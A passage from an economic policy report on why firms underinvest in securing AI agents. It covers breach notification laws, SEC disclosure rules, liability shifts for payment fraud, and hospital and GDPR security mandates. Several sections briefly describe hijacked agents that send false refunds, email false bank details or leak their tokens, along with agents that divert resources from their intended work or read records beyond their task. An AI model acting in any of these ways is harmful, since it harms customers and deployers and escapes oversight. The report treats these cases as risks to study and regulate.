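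Some private losses are gains for someone else. If the clients who leave the vendor move to a competitor, the competitor gains the $4m in profit that the vendor loses, so it isn't a social loss. Excluding it lowers the vendor's ratio from 3.6 to 3.2.

### Using agents less

The formula treats the agent's access as fixed, but a firm can reduce its risk by giving agents less to do. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models a firm that chooses how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on defence. In the model, wider deployment makes a breach more likely and more damaging. Choi also assumes that firms give more capable AI broader access before they can limit that access, so greater capability makes a breach more damaging too.

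In this model, the firm's best defence per unit of deployment is √(λθ) − 1, where λ measures the size of breach losses and θ the AI's capability. If outsiders lose e times as much as the firm does, replacing λ with (1 + e)λ gives the social optimum. One of Choi's examples is a financial firm with λ = 1.25, θ = 2 and e = 1.

| | Firm's choice | Social optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | 1.84 | 0.53 |
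| Defence per unit of deployment | 0.58 | 1.24 |
| Total defence | 1.07 | 0.65 |

The firm spends more in total on defence than is socially optimal, yet still imposes too much risk on others. To reach the optimum, it would have to cut deployment by about 70% and protect what remains twice as well. A researcher who looked only at its security budget could conclude that it was overinvesting.

Choi assumes values of e from 0.3 for retail to 1.5 for health care. The vendor's figures above imply an e of about 3.3, measured against its loss before insurance. Damage can also spread in ways that neither estimate includes. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) applies Kunreuther and Heal's argument about interdependent security to agents in finance. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), agents that divert resources from their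 intended work raise the chance of a loss that hits many firms at once.

### How firms secure agents now

Most of the surveys come from companies that sell the protection the surveys find missing, so the questions and the choice of results may make the problem look worse than it is. Zorz's article reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers that Illumio, a security vendor, apparently paid for. Strata, which sells identity software, commissioned the Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026). The Alliance, an industry association, summarised the results in *Survey finds that enterprises are in time to trust phase*.

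The Cloud Security Alliance also surveyed 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026, according to Security Point Break (2026). The vendor Aembit distributes the resulting report, *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026). Another vendor, Netskope, publishes Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026), which covers 1,253 professionals. *The End of Human Speed Security* comes from Snyk, which sells code-checking tools, and *New Research Shows AI Agents Are Outpacing Identity Security* comes from the Identity Defined Security Alliance, an industry group.

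| Practice | Finding | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | 21% keep a real-time list of their agents | Cloud Security Alliance, for Strata |
| Access limits | 22% apply access rules very consistently to agents | Security Point Break, on the Aembit report |
| Stored secrets | All use some long-lived credentials; 45% use any short-lived ones | Identity Defined Security Alliance |
| Human approval | 70% let AI take actions that needed approval a year ago | Zorz, on the Illumio survey |
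| Audit | 49% can see and audit every action an agent takes | Zorz, on the Illumio survey |
| Enforcement | 23% enforce AI security at the moment of action | Cybersecurity Insiders, for Netskope |
| Budgets | 90% and 76% raised spending on AI security | Cybersecurity Insiders and Snyk |

Firms are also slow to respond. Detection and response take 15 hours on average, according to a survey of 600 security chiefs by the vendor Trellix (Pogorelec, 2026, *Most companies count AI agents as insiders*). An attacker who took $10,000 an hour through the furniture shop's agent would have $150,000 in that time. In another survey, about 4% of organisations first learned of trouble from a customer or outside partner (SecureWorld, *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise*).

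In a Cybersecurity Insiders survey, agents had write access to email at 40% of organisations, but only 8% gave them write access to identity providers, which control who can log in to other systems. Firms may be more careful with their most dangerous credentials, or few agents may need them.

The budget figures show that spending is rising but not whether it is high enough. TechVerda's *AI Agents*, a secondary source, puts agents' share of security budgets at 6%. If the listed firm spent $20m a year on security, that share would be $1.2m, which is more than three times the social optimum for the one agent in the estimate but far too little if the firm ran 100 such agents.

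### Why a missing control isn't proof

A missing control shows underinvestment only if the control would save society more than it costs. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 small requests each working day, and a person earning $30 an hour needs a minute to approve each one. Approval costs about $125,000 a year. If it halves a 2% yearly chance of a $1m social loss, it saves an average of $10,000 a year. Some of the 70% of firms that dropped approvals were therefore probably right to do so.

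A firm may also have protection that a survey about AI controls misses. *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* (Zeltser, 2026) describes a survey of more than 300 security professionals that Zeltser ran with a fellow practitioner, Sounil Yu. Respondents most often secured AI with general-purpose tools they already had. Agents' credentials were among the assets that worried respondents most and among those least likely to have dedicated controls.

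The case for underinvestment is stronger for basic, inexpensive measures. Starting a list of agents may take a few days' work, and without one a firm can't reliably withdraw credentials it no longer needs. But these measures protect the firm as well as outsiders. A firm that neglects them may be spending less than is in its own interest, and losses to outsiders can't explain that.

If weak penalties were the main cause of underinvestment, firms would protect credentials to their own money much better than credentials to other people's data. A good test would compare how well the same firm protects each. These surveys report only overall practices, so they can't separate weak penalties from other causes.

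### Other explanations for weak protection

Many firms don't know which AI agents they are running. The Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* reports that 68% of organisations still believed they had strong visibility. In Delinea's *2026 Identity Security Report* (2026), 82% were very confident that they could find the non-human accounts and credentials with access to their live systems, but fewer than a third checked in real time how these were used.

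Ignorance alone could produce a large shortfall. If the vendor believed its chance of a hijacking was 4% when it was really 10%, it would spend about $36,000, less than a third of its private optimum. But a firm has less reason to look for agents if it would bear little of the harm they cause, so weak penalties may cause some of the ignorance.

**Immature tools.** Only 27% of IT leaders in Okta's *Survey* agreed that their identity systems were fully equipped to manage agents at scale. *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that four in ten companies haven't worked out how agents that use their APIs should log in. This explanation fits prompt injection well, since nobody has a complete defence to buy. It fits stored secrets less well, because expiring credentials and limits on which internet addresses may connect are both older than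 today's agents. Such address limits protected Okta in the Drift theft. Yet 44% of organisations in the Strata survey used or planned to use permanent API keys for agents, and 43% usernames and passwords.

**Haste.** In the Illumio survey, 62% of respondents agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio told Zorz that firms don't want to disrupt a useful workflow, so they put off restricting the agent until they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". Launching early can make sense if the extra income exceeds the extra risk to everyone, but that doesn't justify leaving credentials active after a project ends. Companies had paused, discontinued or abandoned 31% of their agent pilots, according to research by the vendor Cequence and the consulting firm KPMG, and many of those pilots had real credentials that nobody removed.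 Removing them would not have disrupted any useful work.

**Unapproved agents.** Markovic (2026) reports in *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* that employees build agents inside sales and project-management software that often run on the employees' own credentials and escape the usual controls. The finding comes from Nudge Security, a vendor. An employee who connects an agent to the company mailbox saves an hour a day and bears almost none of the loss if someone hijacks the agent. A larger penalty on the firm would change this only if managers found the agent and set rules for it.

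That requires somebody to be responsible. In Zeltser and Yu's survey, the security chief or central security leadership was primarily accountable for AI security decisions at fewer than half of the organisations. One in eight respondents said their organisation hadn't yet decided who was accountable. They were about twice as likely as respondents whose security chief was accountable to report no dedicated control for any AI asset. The group is small, and organisations that haven't assigned responsibility may be disorganised in other ways too.

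### Evidence that firms do respond

Business customers put some pressure on vendors. In Okta's survey, 98% of people who decide on software purchases said they would consider controls on agents when renewing contracts, and 17% said these would be a significant requirement. If 17% of the vendor's clients left after a hijacking instead of 5%, its private loss would rise to $14.2m and it would spend $277,000 on protection. The ratio of social to private spending would fall from 3.6 to 1.8. But Okta sells such controls, and clients who call security a requirement may still stay once they see the cost of moving their records.

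Security chiefs in the Trellix survey worry about personal liability, which may lead them to ask for a larger security budget than the firm's expected loss would justify. Other executives may not share this concern. In a survey by the vendor Arkose Labs, 76% of respondents said their top executives were not deeply involved in decisions about agent security or didn't understand the risks well.

The 60% of business leaders who said they had slowed their adoption of AI for fear of errors may have reduced their risk without spending anything on security, as firms do in Choi's model. Still, a survey of more than 500 security professionals by the training organisation SANS found that 74% of organisations already use agents or automations that need credentials, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Governance Gaps Emerge as AI Agents Drive 76% Increase in NHIs*.

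The slowdown is good evidence that managers respond to losses they expect to bear themselves, but weaker evidence that they consider losses to others, because an agent's errors often hurt its deployer first. A vendor might delay an agent that could delete the vendor's own files but still launch one that holds 700 clients' tokens.

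## What breach notification laws changed

Breach notification laws require firms to tell affected people, and often regulators, about a breach. California passed the first such law in 2002, and by 2018 every US state had one. The laws seem to have made firms slightly more careful, but researchers disagree about whether breaches became rarer. Many agent failures fall outside these laws, because a thief can misuse an agent's credentials without taking any of the personal data the laws list.

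### How disclosure could make firms more careful

A firm with no duty to disclose can keep quiet about a breach, and customers who never hear of it can neither leave nor sue. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti describe lawmakers' hope that publicity would shame careless firms and that fear of it would push others to improve before they suffered a breach. Firms would also have to pay for letters, call centres and often credit monitoring. The people affected could protect themselves by closing accounts or freezing their credit reports, which makes it harder for criminals to borrow in their names.

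In the Gordon-Loeb model, all of these costs raise the firm's private loss. If they add 10% to the retailer's $5m loss, its optimal security spending rises 7%, from $216,000 to about $232,000. So a law could work as intended and still have an effect too small for researchers to detect easily.

When victims protect themselves, the external loss falls, but the firm has no added reason to be careful. The legal scholar Fred Cate, whom Romanosky and colleagues quote, objected that if breaches do real harm, notices merely shift the burden to somebody else, and if they don't, notices are an unnecessary cost. He also thought consumers might stop paying attention if they got too many notices.

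Shaming firms over breaches works only if somebody reacts, and Hydari and colleagues argue that when customers don't, as with Home Depot's breach, it casts doubt on the laws' effectiveness. Some firms may also prefer not to disclose a breach. In 2009 Arizona and Arkansas capped the civil penalty for breaking the notification law at $10,000, and Florida at $500,000. A firm that expected publicity to cost it $1m might choose to risk the penalty, although many states set no maximum.

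### How staggered laws make a test possible

States passed breach notification laws in different years, so researchers can estimate the laws' effect using difference-in-differences. If identity-theft complaints fall from 100 to 95 per 100,000 people in a state that adopts a law, and rise from 100 to 101 in a state without one, the estimated effect is a fall of 6 complaints per 100,000 people.

States without a law are an imperfect comparison group because the duty to notify depends on where the customer lives. A shop in Oregon that leaks a Californian's data must follow California's law. A national retailer therefore came under that law when it took effect in July 2003, and a later law in its home state may have changed little. This makes the measured effect smaller than the true one. The comparison group also shrank quickly, since 45 states had a law by the end of 2009.

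### Newer servers and more encryption

The most direct evidence on security practice comes from *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment in Securing Their Digital Infrastructure?* (Murciano-Goroff, 2019). When someone visits a website, the server usually sends the name and version of its software along with the page. The Internet Archive, a nonprofit library of old web pages, saves these details. Murciano-Goroff used them to work out how old the server software was at 213,810 companies. Newer versions fix known flaws, and the study found that firms with older software were more likely to be hacked. Updating takes work, because a firm may have to take its site offline or rewrite pages that the new version can't run.

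After California passed its breach notification law, firms headquartered there used server software that was 1.8–2.8% newer than it would otherwise have been. One estimate of the difference is about ten days, which implies that the software was typically about 19 months old. The effect was largest among bigger firms, and companies with very popular websites moved to software about a month newer.

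Firms elsewhere with Californian customers also had to obey the law, so the comparison probably understates its effect. Firms may also have spent money on protections that outsiders can't see. But California has many technology companies, which might have modernised their servers at that time for other reasons.

Many notification laws exempt firms from telling customers about lost data if the data were encrypted. Murciano-Goroff reports that Miller and Tucker (2011) found more encryption at hospitals in states with such an exemption. A hospital can avoid having to notify patients by encrypting their data, without improving any other part of its security.

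Encryption protects patients when someone steals a laptop, but it does little against a thief who logs in as an authorised user, because the system decrypts the records for him. Miller and Tucker found no overall fall in publicised data losses among hospitals that used encryption.

### Identity theft

Romanosky and colleagues measured harm to victims using identity-theft complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from 2002 to 2009, with 800 observations, one for each state in each half-year. They estimated that breach notification laws reduced identity theft by 5.7% in their working paper and 6.1% in the published version. The FTC collects complaints in the same way in every state, so they are easier to compare than counts of breaches. However, a letter about a breach may prompt complaints from people who otherwise wouldn't have complained, which would hide part of any fall in identity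 theft.

The 6.1% reduction would be large if it applied to all identity theft, because most identity theft doesn't come from firms. The paper cites a study of 517 Secret Service cases, in which firms were the source in 26.5% of the cases with a known source. If that share is typical, the laws would have prevented almost a quarter of the identity theft that originates in firms. That seems too large an effect for laws that made servers ten days newer, so victims' own precautions may account for much of it, or the estimate may be too high.

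Later studies are less encouraging. Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, also found a fall in identity theft from 2005 to 2010, but no significant change over 2005 to 2019 as a whole. Kesari (2022), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, used synthetic control, which compares each state with a weighted mix of other states that resembled it before its law. Kesari found only small effects from basic notification duties and from giving individuals a right to sue.

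Two details of the laws mattered more in Kesari's results. Requiring firms to notify state regulators reduced identity-theft reports by about 10%, perhaps because regulators, unlike most customers, can investigate. Requiring notices even for low-risk breaches raised reports by 4%. This could be because people received too many letters, as Cate worried, or because the letters prompted more people to file reports. Kesari (2024) suggests that states try automatically enrolling consumers in identity-theft protection or rewarding strong security directly.

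### Whether breaches became rarer

Vaaler and Greenwood found that breaches did not fall after states passed notification laws, but Kim, Wang and Wu (2024), in *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification*, found a significant fall. Both used difference-in-differences and relied on the laws' staggered dates.

Vaaler and Greenwood counted the breaches and exposed records in each state and the District of Columbia for each year from 2005 to 2019, a total of 765 observations. The margins of error are wide, although they describe their findings as "precisely estimated nulls". There were about 4% fewer breaches with a notification law, but the 95% range runs from a 24% fall to a 21% rise. For exposed records, it runs from a fall of about 70% to a more than fourfold increase.

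They also tested whether the effect was too small to matter, treating anything below 36% of a standard deviation as negligible. For the number of breaches, that threshold is 6.75 per state per year. Their source lists an average of about 12 per state per year, so a law that prevented half of them would count as having a negligible effect.

Their breach counts come from the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a nonprofit that collects reports from government agencies, the media and others. A notification law makes more breaches public, which can hide a drop in the total. Suppose 40 of a state's 100 breaches a year become public. If a law cuts the total to 80 but half of them now become public, the count is still 40. Romanosky and colleagues avoided using breach counts for this reason.

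Vaaler and Greenwood knew about the problem, since 14 states began publishing breach reports during the period they studied. They repeated the analysis without breaches reported by state attorneys general, and separately for health-care breaches, for which the data come largely from federal sources. They still found no significant change. These checks help, but a journalist may learn of a breach from a letter the law required, so the remaining reports may also depend on the law.

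The data begin in 2005, when California and 11 other states, including New York, already had laws or were adopting them, so the study has no earlier data for comparison in those states. It also attributes some large breaches entirely to the firm's home state, even when most victims lived elsewhere.

When states adopt laws at different times, the standard calculation compares each new adopter partly with states that already have a law. Those states are a poor benchmark if their own laws are still taking effect. Vaaler and Greenwood's breakdown for exposed records implies that about 85% of the weight rests on comparisons with these states. The other 15% comes from comparing early adopters with states that had no law yet, and it shows a fall in exposed records of almost 80%. That fall could easily be due to chance, and a newer method designed to avoid the benchmark problem showed no clear fall.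 Neither check covers the number of breaches, which is closer to what Kim and colleagues measured.

Kim and colleagues studied individual firms. A state's total can stay level even as each firm becomes safer if more firms hold sensitive data. The fall was larger among firms that relied more on sensitive customer data or held more digital and other intangible assets. Firms subject to the laws were also more likely to appoint executives with IT expertise and to fix weaknesses in their IT controls.

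Better reporting would make a fall in breaches harder to detect, so it can't easily explain the fall that Kim and colleagues found. The evidence on executives and controls also supports their result and doesn't rely on breach counts. But California's law already covered many firms in other states because they had customers there, so it is a little surprising that later laws made a clear difference. Something else may have changed in the states that passed those laws at about the same time.

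The two studies may be compatible. A moderate fall concentrated among firms with a lot of sensitive data would fit within Vaaler and Greenwood's margin of error, and Murciano-Goroff also found the largest response among bigger firms. The evidence doesn't show that notification laws made an ordinary deployer, such as the furniture shop, safer, but it does make a very large effect unlikely. In the earlier estimate, the software vendor would have to spend 3.6 times as much to reach the social optimum, and nothing in these studies suggests that disclosure alone could cause an increase that large.

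### Saving for a breach

A firm that expects breaches to cost more can set aside cash to pay for them. In *Data breaches and corporate liquidity management*, Boasiako and Keefe (2021) found that US firms held more cash after states passed notification laws. The result held when they excluded Californian firms, which made up 18% of their observations. The effect disappeared when they assigned the laws' dates to states at random, as it should if the laws caused it.

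This suggests that managers took the laws seriously. Holding more cash doesn't prevent breaches, but it may help victims because the firm can pay more compensation. Firms that suffered a breach also increased their cash, while raising less outside funding and cutting investment. That conflicts with Mutallimov and colleagues' finding that breached firms borrowed and invested more.

Disclosure may also hurt firms less as it becomes common. *The impact of federal and state notification laws on security breach announcements* (2014) found that share prices fell less after breach announcements once the laws were in force. Investors may have become used to breach news. The laws may also have forced firms to announce minor breaches that they would once have kept quiet, which would lower the average fall without reducing the fall after a serious breach.

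### The SEC's incident rule

State laws are mainly for the people whose data leaked, whereas the filings that Block studied are for investors. The SEC (2023) required these filings from December 2023 under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form for important company news. A firm must file within four business days of deciding that an incident is material, rather than of discovering it, according to Jenner & Block's *SEC Adopts Rules on Cybersecurity Risk Management, Strategy, Governance and Incident Disclosure*. In judging whether an incident is material, firms should consider harm to their reputation and the chance of lawsuits as well as direct costs, according to JD Supra. The US Attorney General can have a filing delayed to protect national security or public safety.

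Before the SEC's disclosure rule, firms disclosed only 43% of 2021's breaches in SEC filings, after an average delay of 79 days, according to SecureWorld's *New U.S. SEC Cybersecurity Rules Require Prompt Disclosures*. *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosures and Capital Markets* finds that after the rule, firms were more likely to file an 8-K and told investors about breaches much sooner. Their first filings were shorter and less specific, but firms updated them more often. Some loss of detail is probably unavoidable when a firm reports a breach before finishing its investigation.

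The same study finds that share prices react more strongly to an 8-K than to other breach disclosures, even after accounting for the severity of the incident, so a firm may want to avoid the form, or at least avoid calling an incident material. *Grounded Event Extraction from SEC 8-K Filings with a Fine-Grained Taxonomy* (2026) identified 309 filings about cybersecurity incidents by their content, and only 48 used Item 1.05. About two-thirds of the filings made after the rule took effect still appeared under other items, mostly the catch-all Item 8.01.

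Many of those firms were probably following the advice of an SEC official who, in May 2024, encouraged firms to use another item, such as 8.01, for incidents they hadn't judged material. Some may have been playing down serious incidents.

A companion rule, Item 106, requires firms to describe each year how they manage cybersecurity risk. Haapamäki and Sihvonen analysed 3,440 of these descriptions from 2024. They judged quality by length, repetition and specificity, and found that it depended mainly on factors such as the firm's size and financial performance. A detailed description may therefore reflect a large legal department as much as good security. None of these studies measures whether firms became harder to attack.

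The rule's future is uncertain. In January 2026 SEC chair Paul Atkins opened a review of Regulation S-K, the disclosure rules that include Item 106 (*SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, 2026). In April five financial trade associations asked the SEC to rescind or narrow both Item 106 and Item 1.05, according to freewritings.law. In SIFMA's *Reforming Regulation S-K's Cybersecurity Disclosures (Joint Trades)*, they argued that writing the annual descriptions takes time away from improving defences.

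SEC commissioner Mark Uyeda wanted to simplify Item 106 to avoid "shaming or indirectly compelling companies to change practices", according to BCLP's *SEC soliciting comments on potential deregulation of public company disclosures*. State lawmakers wanted their notification laws to create that kind of pressure. The SEC's next proposal from the review, *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (November 2026), would leave Item 106 unchanged. Both cybersecurity requirements remain in force for now.

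### Which agent failures the laws would reveal

State laws generally define a breach as the unauthorised acquisition of computerised personal information, according to Romanosky and colleagues. Personal information usually means a name and another listed item, such as a driver's licence or credit card number. California's list also includes medical information and passwords.

According to Vaaler and Greenwood, 33 of the 51 laws apply when an outsider acquires the data and 14 when an outsider gains access to it. The other four apply only if the data is misused or at risk of misuse. Thirty of the laws also excuse a firm from sending notices if harm is unlikely.

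The furniture shop's agent could cause a lot of damage without meeting these definitions.

| What the hijacked agent does | Notice under a typical state law | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sends false refunds to the attacker | No | The attacker takes money, not listed data |
| Emails false bank details to customers | No | The attacker may acquire no data at all |
| Deletes or changes customers' orders | Usually no | Nobody outside the shop acquires the data |
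| Reveals its own access token | Usually no, unless the thief uses it to get listed data | A token for the shop's systems isn't a customer's personal information |
| Forwards customers' letters and addresses | Usually no | A name and address alone aren't enough |
| Forwards card numbers with names and security codes | Yes | The attacker acquires listed data |

The shop may still have to tell some customers, since those who paid into the wrong bank account will ask where their furniture is and the others may need a warning. But no notification law would make the shop tell the public or a regulator that an attacker had controlled its agent.

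Firms also disclose stolen keys when customers need to replace them. DysruptionHub's *Acquia tells customers to replace security keys after cyberattack* (2026) describes such a case at a cloud-software company, though it doesn't appear to have involved an AI agent. Acquia needed its customers' help to secure their systems again. A deployer that can replace all of its agent's keys itself has no such reason to tell anyone.

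European law covers more of these failures. Under the GDPR, personal data means any information about an identifiable person, and a breach includes unauthorised loss or alteration. A European furniture shop would normally have to tell its regulator within 72 hours that an agent had forwarded customers' letters, unless the leak was unlikely to put anyone at risk. A hijacked agent that gave away only the shop's own money would probably still go unreported.

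The SEC rule covers unauthorised events that endanger a company's systems or the information in them, not just personal data, so it could apply to a hijacked agent that deleted files or misused a token. But it applies only to listed firms and material incidents, so a large retailer probably wouldn't report losing $200,000 to false refunds.

The encryption exemption also fits agents poorly. An agent needs readable data, so the systems it uses decrypt records before handing them over. If the agent then forwards those records to an attacker, encryption in the database doesn't protect them. The exemption generally wouldn't apply to the forwarded copy, so the firm would still owe notices for any listed data. A firm that bought encryption mainly to avoid sending notices would therefore have spent its money on the wrong protection for an agent.

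Notification laws may also miss cases where an agent reads data it shouldn't without an attacker's involvement. California's law, like many others, doesn't count good-faith acquisition by a firm's "employee or agent" as a breach if the information isn't disclosed further. Lawmakers were thinking of people, but a firm could argue that the exception covers software working on its behalf. For example, if a coding assistant read employees' records while looking for a missing file, the firm might not have to notify the employees, even if the assistant copied the records into a log that hundreds of staff could read.

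A firm also has to know what happened. If the shop keeps no record of what the agent read and sent, it may not be able to tell whether an attacker acquired any listed data. A shop that keeps good logs could therefore have to send notices that a less careful competitor would never know it owed.

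## What security mandates and shifts of liability changed

Notification laws rely on customers, investors and courts to make a breach expensive. A government or an industry can act more directly by requiring firms to adopt a protection, or by moving a loss onto the party that failed to adopt one, which is called a liability shift. Changes in who pays for payment fraud have clearly changed firms' behavior, and a recent British change has probably reduced fraud. Mandates seem to raise security spending, but the evidence that they prevent breaches is weaker.

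### The American switch to chip cards

The magnetic stripe on a payment card gives a shop's terminal the same data at every purchase, so a thief who copies the data can make a working counterfeit. A chip generates a new code for each purchase, which makes copied data almost useless. But chips help only if the bank issues a chip card and the shop buys a terminal that reads it. Until shortly before 2015, American banks issued almost only stripe cards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The EMV Chip Card Transition* (2015).

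Before 1 October 2015, the bank that issued a card bore the loss when someone used a counterfeit of it in a shop. From that date, the card networks made the shop bear the loss if the genuine card had a chip and the shop had no chip terminal. The bank still paid if both had adopted chips or neither had. This gave banks a reason to issue chip cards, which shifted losses to shops without chip terminals, and gave those shops a reason to buy terminals, which shifted the losses back.

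American banks and shops both switched to chips. Fumiko Hayashi of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City reports that the share of in-person credit and ordinary debit card transactions using both a chip card and a chip terminal rose from under 5% in 2015 to nearly 90% in 2022. Nearly all American shops faced the new liability rule at once, so there is no unaffected group to compare them with, and the breaches at Target and Home Depot may have hastened the change. But American banks and shops had not followed when other countries began using chips in the 2000s, so the rule probably caused much of the adoption.

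The effect on fraud is less clear. Some debit networks usually ask for a PIN, while others, including Visa's and Mastercard's, traditionally relied on a signature and stopped requiring one in 2018.

| Counterfeit fraud per $10,000 of in-person debit spending | 2015 | 2017 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks that usually ask for a PIN | $3.20 | $4.40 | $1.70 |
| Networks that usually don't | $9.00 | $6.60 | $9.10 |

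In Australia and France, the figure for credit and debit cards together was about $0.10 in 2021. The difference may be partly because American cards kept their stripes and many terminals still accepted them. Criminals copy stripe data with hidden readers on cash machines and fuel pumps, then make a card with a damaged chip so that the terminal reads the stripe instead. Chips also don't stop a thief who has the real card if nobody asks for a PIN. Fraud with lost or stolen cards almost tripled from 2015 to 2021 on the networks that usually don't ask for one.

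Mastercard had reported better early results, with counterfeit costs falling by 54% in the year to April 2016 at retailers that had completed or nearly completed the switch, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Says Fraud Costs Dropped 54% Since (EMV) October 2015* (2016). That figure overstates the national fall because criminals could take their counterfeit cards to other shops.

Criminals could also use stolen card numbers online, where the chip isn't used. Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas (2018) note that fraud rates for remote purchases rose in the same period. But a later briefing from the Kansas City Fed found no significant increase for debit cards. The rate rose by less than $3 per $10,000 from 2015 to 2017 and then fell. The briefing suggests that criminals had little reason to move online while counterfeit cards still worked in shops, so a more thorough switch to chips might have pushed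 more fraud online.

The shift moved losses onto shops. On the networks that usually don't ask for a PIN, shops lost $7.90 per $10,000 of in-person debit spending in 2021, while banks lost $4.30 and cardholders $2.50. Digital Transactions reports that shops also had to buy terminals and cope with some cards that required a PIN, some that required a signature and some that required neither. American Banker's *EMV's proving its mettle in counterfeit reduction* describes the conversion as more costly and time-consuming for fuel stations than for other shops. Partly because of the higher costs, the networks postponed the fuel stations' deadline from 2017 to 2020.

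### Making banks refund their customers

American banks bear most of the loss from unauthorised payments. A customer's share is limited to $50, but the limit rises to $500 if the customer is slow to report the loss, and can disappear for later thefts if the customer ignores a statement for more than 60 days. Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore recounted in 2006 that British banks had been freer to blame customers for disputed withdrawals, yet spent more on security and suffered more fraud than American banks. They thought British bank staff had grown careless because complaints cost the banks little. This comparison is weak evidence because the two countries' banks differ in many other ways, but it shows why a security budget is a poor measure of success.

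These protections don't cover customers who are tricked into sending money to a criminal, because they authorised the payment. Many large British banks had joined a voluntary code to refund victims of such scams. In 2023 its members refunded 68% of their customers' losses, while most other payment firms refunded far less. The firm that received the stolen money generally paid nothing. Since October 2024, the sending and receiving firms have had to refund eligible victims up to £85,000 per claim and split the cost equally.

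Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the payments regulator commissioned, measured scams by the date they happened. The monthly value of scams was about 21% lower in the year after the rule took effect than in April to December 2023, a fall of £73m a year. The share of losses that victims got back rose from 54% to 65%.

The rule applied to every firm at the same time, so the evaluation has no control group and relies partly on comparisons between firms. The five that had received the most scam money relative to their payments cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by at most 23%. Some of this would have happened anyway, because a firm with an unusually bad nine months tends to do better afterwards. The firms' own accounts also suggest that the rule had an effect, since those outside the old code, whose liability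 rose most, were more likely to describe large new investments. One said that the prospect of paying refunds led its chief executive to review its fraud controls, and called the rule "the main driver behind the investment".

The same regulator had begun publishing large banks' fraud and refund figures in October 2023. Firms used the figures to compare themselves with each other, but few cited them as a reason to invest. Frontier Economics also found no clear sign that poor performers lost more customers. In this market, having to pay seems to have mattered more than bad publicity.

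There is also little sign that refunds made customers careless. Only 24% of consumers knew about the policy, and firms rejected about 3% of claims by value because the customer had not been careful enough.

The gains look smaller after subtracting the costs:

| Change each year | Amount |
|---|---|
| Fall in scams that the rule covers | £73m |
| Firms' extra spending on prevention, claims and reporting | −£44m to −£56m |
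| Expected fall in scams that victims hadn't yet reported | £18m |
| Rise in scams that send money abroad, which the rule doesn't cover | −£39m |
| Total | −£4m to £8m |

The total assumes the rule caused the whole rise in scams sending money abroad, which probably overstates the rule's effect. It also assumes scams would otherwise have stayed at their 2023 level. Frontier Economics expects they would have grown, partly because criminals now have AI tools, and so concludes that the rule has a net benefit. The regulator, the PSR, accepts that criminals are adapting.

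### Hospitals and security for show

American hospitals have had to follow federal security rules for electronic patient records since 2005. Hospitals pay for the protections, while patients bear much of the harm from a leak.

In *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) studied more than 5,000 hospitals and 938 breaches from 2005 to 2013. They counted how many of ten security technologies each hospital had adopted and found that hospitals with more of them had more breaches. This could be because hospitals with more to steal buy more protection, or because better-equipped hospitals notice more breaches.

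Angst and colleagues propose that some hospitals adopt technology for show, buying products to satisfy regulators and peers without changing how their staff work. Because this can't be observed directly, they used a statistical model to sort hospitals into two groups by how their breach risk changed over time. In one group, risk rose steeply, and it rose faster at hospitals with more security technology. Hospitals in this group tended to be smaller, older, for-profit or faith-based, which mostly matched the researchers' predictions about which hospitals adopt for show.

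That is suggestive at best. The model used breaches to form the groups, so a higher breach count in one group can't confirm that its members were pretending. But two studies by Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson point to the same conclusion. *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (2013) found that in 243 hospitals, compliance did not affect actual security where security operations were already mature. *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (2014) found that hospitals that invested before a breach had fewer failures than those that invested in response to one, but that outside pressure weakened this benefit. That study covered 2,386 hospitals over five years (Johnson, 2013, *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?*). Hospitals that invest voluntarily are probably better run in other ways, which would explain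 part of the difference.

The best-designed of the hospital studies found a modest benefit. From 2011 the US government paid hospitals that attested to "meaningful use" of electronic records, which included analysing their security risks and correcting the problems they found. Kwon and Johnson (2018), in *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, matched hospitals that attested with similar ones and compared them using difference-in-differences. Attesting hospitals soon had fewer breaches by outsiders but did not improve further the next year. Accidental breaches by staff rose at first and later fell, perhaps because staff were learning to use new systems. Deliberate breaches by staff were not linked to attestation. Hospitals chose when to attest, and matching can't remove every difference between those that attested and those that didn't.

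### Bigger budgets under European law

The GDPR requires "appropriate" security for personal data and threatens large fines for violations. RSM's *Impact of the GDPR on Cyber Security Outcomes* (2020), a study for the British government, surveyed 1,233 staff and board members about the previous three years. Among staff, 49% said their organisation had raised spending on at least one of security software, hardware, consultants or recruitment, while 8% reported a cut in at least one. In all, 82% attributed their organisation's security changes to the GDPR at least to a small extent, but only 23% called its introduction the most important factor.

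These are people's recollections, and the survey had no comparison group. Cyberattacks were also in the news during those years. An organisation's own experience seems to have mattered a good deal, since 60% of those that had suffered a disruptive incident raised spending on software, compared with 35% of the others.

The GDPR may have misdirected some of the spending. In the same survey, 36% agreed that it had led to an excessive focus on data protection at the expense of other security, and 27% agreed that it had led to excessive investment. Organisations had changed least in how they managed risks from suppliers. One interviewee at a small construction business said its data was better protected but added, "I don't think the GDPR has made us safer from a cyber attack".

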